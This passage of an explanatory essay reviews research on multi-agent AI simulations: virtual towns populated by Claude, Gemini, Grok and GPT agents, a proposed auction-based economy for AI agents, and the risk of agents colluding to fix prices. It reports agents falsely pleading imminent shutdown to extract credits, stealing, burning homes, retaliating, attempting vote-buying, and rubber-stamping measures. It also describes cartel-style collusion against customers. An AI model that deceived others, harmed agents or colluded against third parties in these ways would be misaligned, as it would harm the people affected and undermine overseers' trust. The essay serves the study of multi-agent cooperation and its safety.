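Claude's agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive members. Over the whole run they cast 98% of their votes in favour, which Akkil and colleagues compare to rubber-stamping. Gemini's agents also added to their constitution but kept committing crimes. GPT-5-mini's agents broke few rules, but they never voted and died because they neglected their own survival, so a low crime rate is poor evidence of cooperation.

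In the towns, an agent would falsely plead poverty, announcing that it was about to shut down and asking several others for a credit each. The donor game rules this out because donors can see exactly what a partner has. The count exaggerates how often agents in the towns did this, because the same plea to five agents counts as five. Even so, Claude's town had the most confirmed cases and no crimes, so a test for only theft and violence would have missed its main form of dishonesty.

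The instructions partly explain the violence. They classed violence as a crime but also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and another's was to gather secrets and take what it could. In the Grok town, these two agents started the first fight. The models responded differently even though all five towns had the same roles. However, the experiment doesn't show how the models would behave without such encouragement.

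In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 recorded crimes. After one of them burned a Claude agent's home, the Claude agent threatened it and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that agents take on the norms of those around them, but retaliation against a single offender seems a simpler explanation. Grok's agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. The first figure covers ten roles and the second only three, so the difference in roles may account for some of the drop.

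Akkil and colleagues compare their towns with two earlier virtual worlds. Smallville, from Stanford, covered up to seven simulated days. Project Sid ran many agents in Minecraft for four hours, and the agents developed specialised roles and managed resources collectively. Both used models from a single company.

### What the laboratory games leave out

An agent in a laboratory fishery can overfish, but it can't steal another agent's catch or burn the boats. The token pool and the virtual towns allowed far more kinds of action, and some agents chose the worst ones. Akkil and colleagues conclude that software should make forbidden actions impossible instead of relying on agents to obey. The $30 limit on bosses worked this way in a much simpler game.

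Behaviour is also harder to judge in the freer settings. In GovSim, researchers can calculate how many fish the agents should take, so they can tell restraint from excessive caution, and greed from miscalculation. No such calculation is possible for a town where the stated goal is to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", so when agents die there, the cause could be selfishness, incompetence or poorly chosen instructions.

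Human owners also change the incentives. In most of the games, an agent that overuses a resource suffers when it runs out, whereas an owner can send an assistant to use up someone else's server capacity and suffer almost none of the harm. But an owner can also change the assistant's instructions or switch it off, and a court can fine a company but not a program. For the crawlers, at least, the people who run them are the more obvious place to start in reducing overuse.

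### Sharing by auction

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets for dividing resources among deployed agents. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for things such as computing power, access to data or a place at the front of a queue. Prices would rise with demand, so an agent that used a busy service heavily would have less to spend elsewhere.

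The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division of resources by an envy test. A division passes if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and a shared computer has one slot free tonight and another tomorrow. Ann values tonight's slot at 80 credits and tomorrow's at 20. Ben values them at 50 and 40. If the prices settle at 60 and 20, Ann buys tonight's slot and Ben buys tomorrow's. Ann then has a slot worth 80 to her and 40 credits left, for a total of 120. If she swapped her slot and remaining credits for Ben's, she would have 100. Ben also has 120 and would have 90 after the swap, so neither envies the other.

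Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might get more for their money even with equal budgets, and they cite early evidence that stronger models negotiate better deals for their users. People without an agent would have no say in the prices. One person could also collect many budgets under false names, so the proposal includes ways to prove that each account belongs to a different human, such as iris scans.

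To build trust between agents, they suggest signed digital certificates that record an agent's past conduct. Automated overseers would watch the market, freeze suspicious transactions and leave the hardest cases to people. Like the contracts and mediators in *CoopEval*, these measures need an institution that can enforce the rules.

The paper doesn't test the proposal. It recommends small supervised trials first, such as managing a university's electricity or sharing water among farms. An auction wouldn't have stopped the crawlers unless SourceHut could have made them pay, and checking every visitor's identity would end the open access that the site exists to provide.

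### When cooperation is unwelcome

Agents that cooperate well could also cooperate against everyone else, for example by fixing prices. Price-fixing has the same structure as the other dilemmas. Suppose two sellers pay 10 per unit for a product and charge whole-number prices, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices match. If both sellers charge 20, each makes 500. If one drops to 19, it makes 900 and the other makes nothing. If they keep undercutting each other down to 11, each makes 50.

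The sellers can avoid this if each threatens to charge 11 for good once the other undercuts. With δ as the chance of another round, keeping the price at 20 is at least as profitable when

500 / (1 − δ) ≥ 900 + 50δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least about 0.47. This is the same calculation that makes cooperation worthwhile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For the sellers the outcome is a success, but customers pay 20 for something that competition would have sold them at 11.

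Communication, reputation and enforceable contracts could all help such a cartel, just as they help agents protect a lake. Bidders in an auction for computing time could also agree not to bid against each other, which would keep prices low and defeat the purpose of the auction. In the token experiment, some agents cooperated to rob others.

The virtual towns offer a little evidence on whether agents would honour corrupt bargains. Akkil and colleagues found about 25 explicit offers to buy votes in the Grok town, but they could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns, and no completed bribes. The deals failed mostly because the promised votes or payments never arrived. Training agents to keep their promises would help them manage a fishery together, but it would also help them run a cartel, so an overseer would have to check whom an agreement harms as well as whether the agents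 keep it.
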